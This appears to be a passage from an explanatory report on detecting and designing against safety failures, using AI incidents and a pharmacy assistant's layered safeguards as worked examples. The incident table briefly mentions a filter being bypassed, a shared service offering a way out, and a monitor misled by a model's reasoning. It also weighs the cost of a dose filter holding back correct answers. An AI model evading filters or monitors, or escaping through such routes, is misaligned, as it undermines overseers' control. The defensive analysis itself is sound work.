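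Slow detection often does more damage than slow repair. Anthropic found three incidents in July 2026, the earliest of which dated from April, and a fourth in August that dated from January. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything either. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The Next Web describes another case, in which some contractors used Anthropic's models without permission. Anthropic closed the gap the same day it learned of it from an outside tip, but the gap had been open for several weeks.

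If a fault makes the pharmacy chain send two parcels a day to the wrong people, and the chain takes 90 days to notice the fault and one day to repair it, 182 parcels go astray. Noticing within a week reduces this to 16. Repairing the fault in an hour instead of a day prevents only about two misdeliveries.

The chain can detect such faults faster by planting dummy orders that the system should hold back and alerting a manager whenever one gets a courier label. One dummy an hour would take 72 minutes of pharmacists' time a day. Undoing the harm is harder, because a recalled parcel may contain medicine that somebody needs, and the chain has to send a replacement before it asks for the first one back.

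### What a debate could have found

Some of these failures were visible in the design, and others appeared only when somebody used the system.

| Failure | What a debate could have found on paper | What needed a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of an answer got past a filter that had flagged it | Nothing, if the design said that the answer stops | Whether it stops in practice |
| One setting turned off both blocking and logging | That both depended on it, if the file listed the settings | Whether anyone had used it on live traffic |
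| A shared service offered a way out | The indirect route | The unknown software flaws that opened it |
| A partner's test environment was online | That nobody had the job of checking | The open connection, which a simple attempt to connect would have revealed |
| A monitor accepted a model's mistaken reasoning | That the two relied on the same text | How often this would mislead the monitor |
| Staff didn't stop a test after an alert | That no rule required it | Whether people follow such a rule at three in the morning |

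Five of the six had at least some sign on paper, but this probably overstates the value of debate. Anyone who knows how an accident happened can easily think of the question that would have prevented it. A red team reading the design beforehand would have had dozens of equally plausible questions, most of them with satisfactory answers. The table is better evidence that debate should come before testing, because a debate can establish that two safeguards depend on the same setting or that nobody checks a connection, and testers then know where to look.

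### The pharmacy assistant redesigned

The pharmacy's designers keep the five original safeguards and change how they depend on each other.

| Change | What it corrects | What it costs customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The refill limit counts patients, not accounts, and adds a monthly maximum | Two safeguards that relied on the account | Somebody going abroad for three months has to call |
| The patient confirms a new address, or any order for sleeping medicines, with a code sent to her phone | Safeguards that all trusted the password | Extra steps, and a problem for people without a mobile phone |
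| The dose filter reads the patient's recent conversations and her list of medicines | A check that saw only one answer at a time | Less privacy, and more correct answers held back for a pharmacist |
| A second check sorts unusual orders before pharmacists see them | More alerts than people can handle | A small risk that a bad order gets through |
| The warehouse prints no label until a pharmacist or the second check has approved an unusual order | The false belief that unchecked orders stayed put | Late parcels when the queue is long |
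| Dummy orders, an off switch and a recall procedure | No plan for after a failure | Occasional hours without answers about doses |

The second check makes the biggest difference to the staff rota, which would otherwise need 15 pharmacists at the busiest time. Many orders are unusual for harmless reasons. For example, a patient may always stock up before Christmas. If the second check can clear 200 of the 300 unusual orders in a busy hour, and pharmacists recheck one in twenty of those at random, they have 110 orders to read in that hour. Six pharmacists can read 120. That leaves little room for a burst of orders, so the chain still needs help from other branches on its worst days.

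Some bad orders will get through. If one unusual order in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the second check wrongly clears 10% of those, about one fraudulent order will get through in every 33 busy hours. The random rechecks will catch few of these, but over time they will show whether the 10% figure is right. The chief pharmacist has to decide whether needing nine fewer pharmacists at the busiest time justifies this risk.

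Sending a code to the patient's phone makes ordering harder for customers who have no mobile phone. If they make up 3% of the chain's 200,000 online customers, 6,000 people need another way to confirm an order. Many of them will be old and take several medicines, so they gain most from home delivery. The chain can call a landline instead, and it can let an adult daughter register as her father's carer so that she no longer needs his password. None of these measures stops a relative who has both the password and the phone, and the designers list that as a residual risk.

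The stricter dose filter will mostly affect people who ask sensible questions. Suppose it sends 2% of the 10,000 daily questions about doses to a pharmacist, and each customer waits 15 minutes for a reply. That is 200 people waiting a total of 50 hours a day. Some will give up and guess. The chain should call a sample of those who left without an answer and ask what they did, because a wrong dose taken at home after a refusal won't appear in the filter's error rate.

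Urgent medicines need a separate rule now that the software no longer releases orders after half an hour. If nobody has decided on an insulin order after 30 minutes, the software alerts a second pharmacist, day or night, who can approve a three-day supply while the full order waits. This means paying somebody to be on call every night. A thief could also exploit the rule, but would get at most three days' insulin before a pharmacist looked at the rest of the order.
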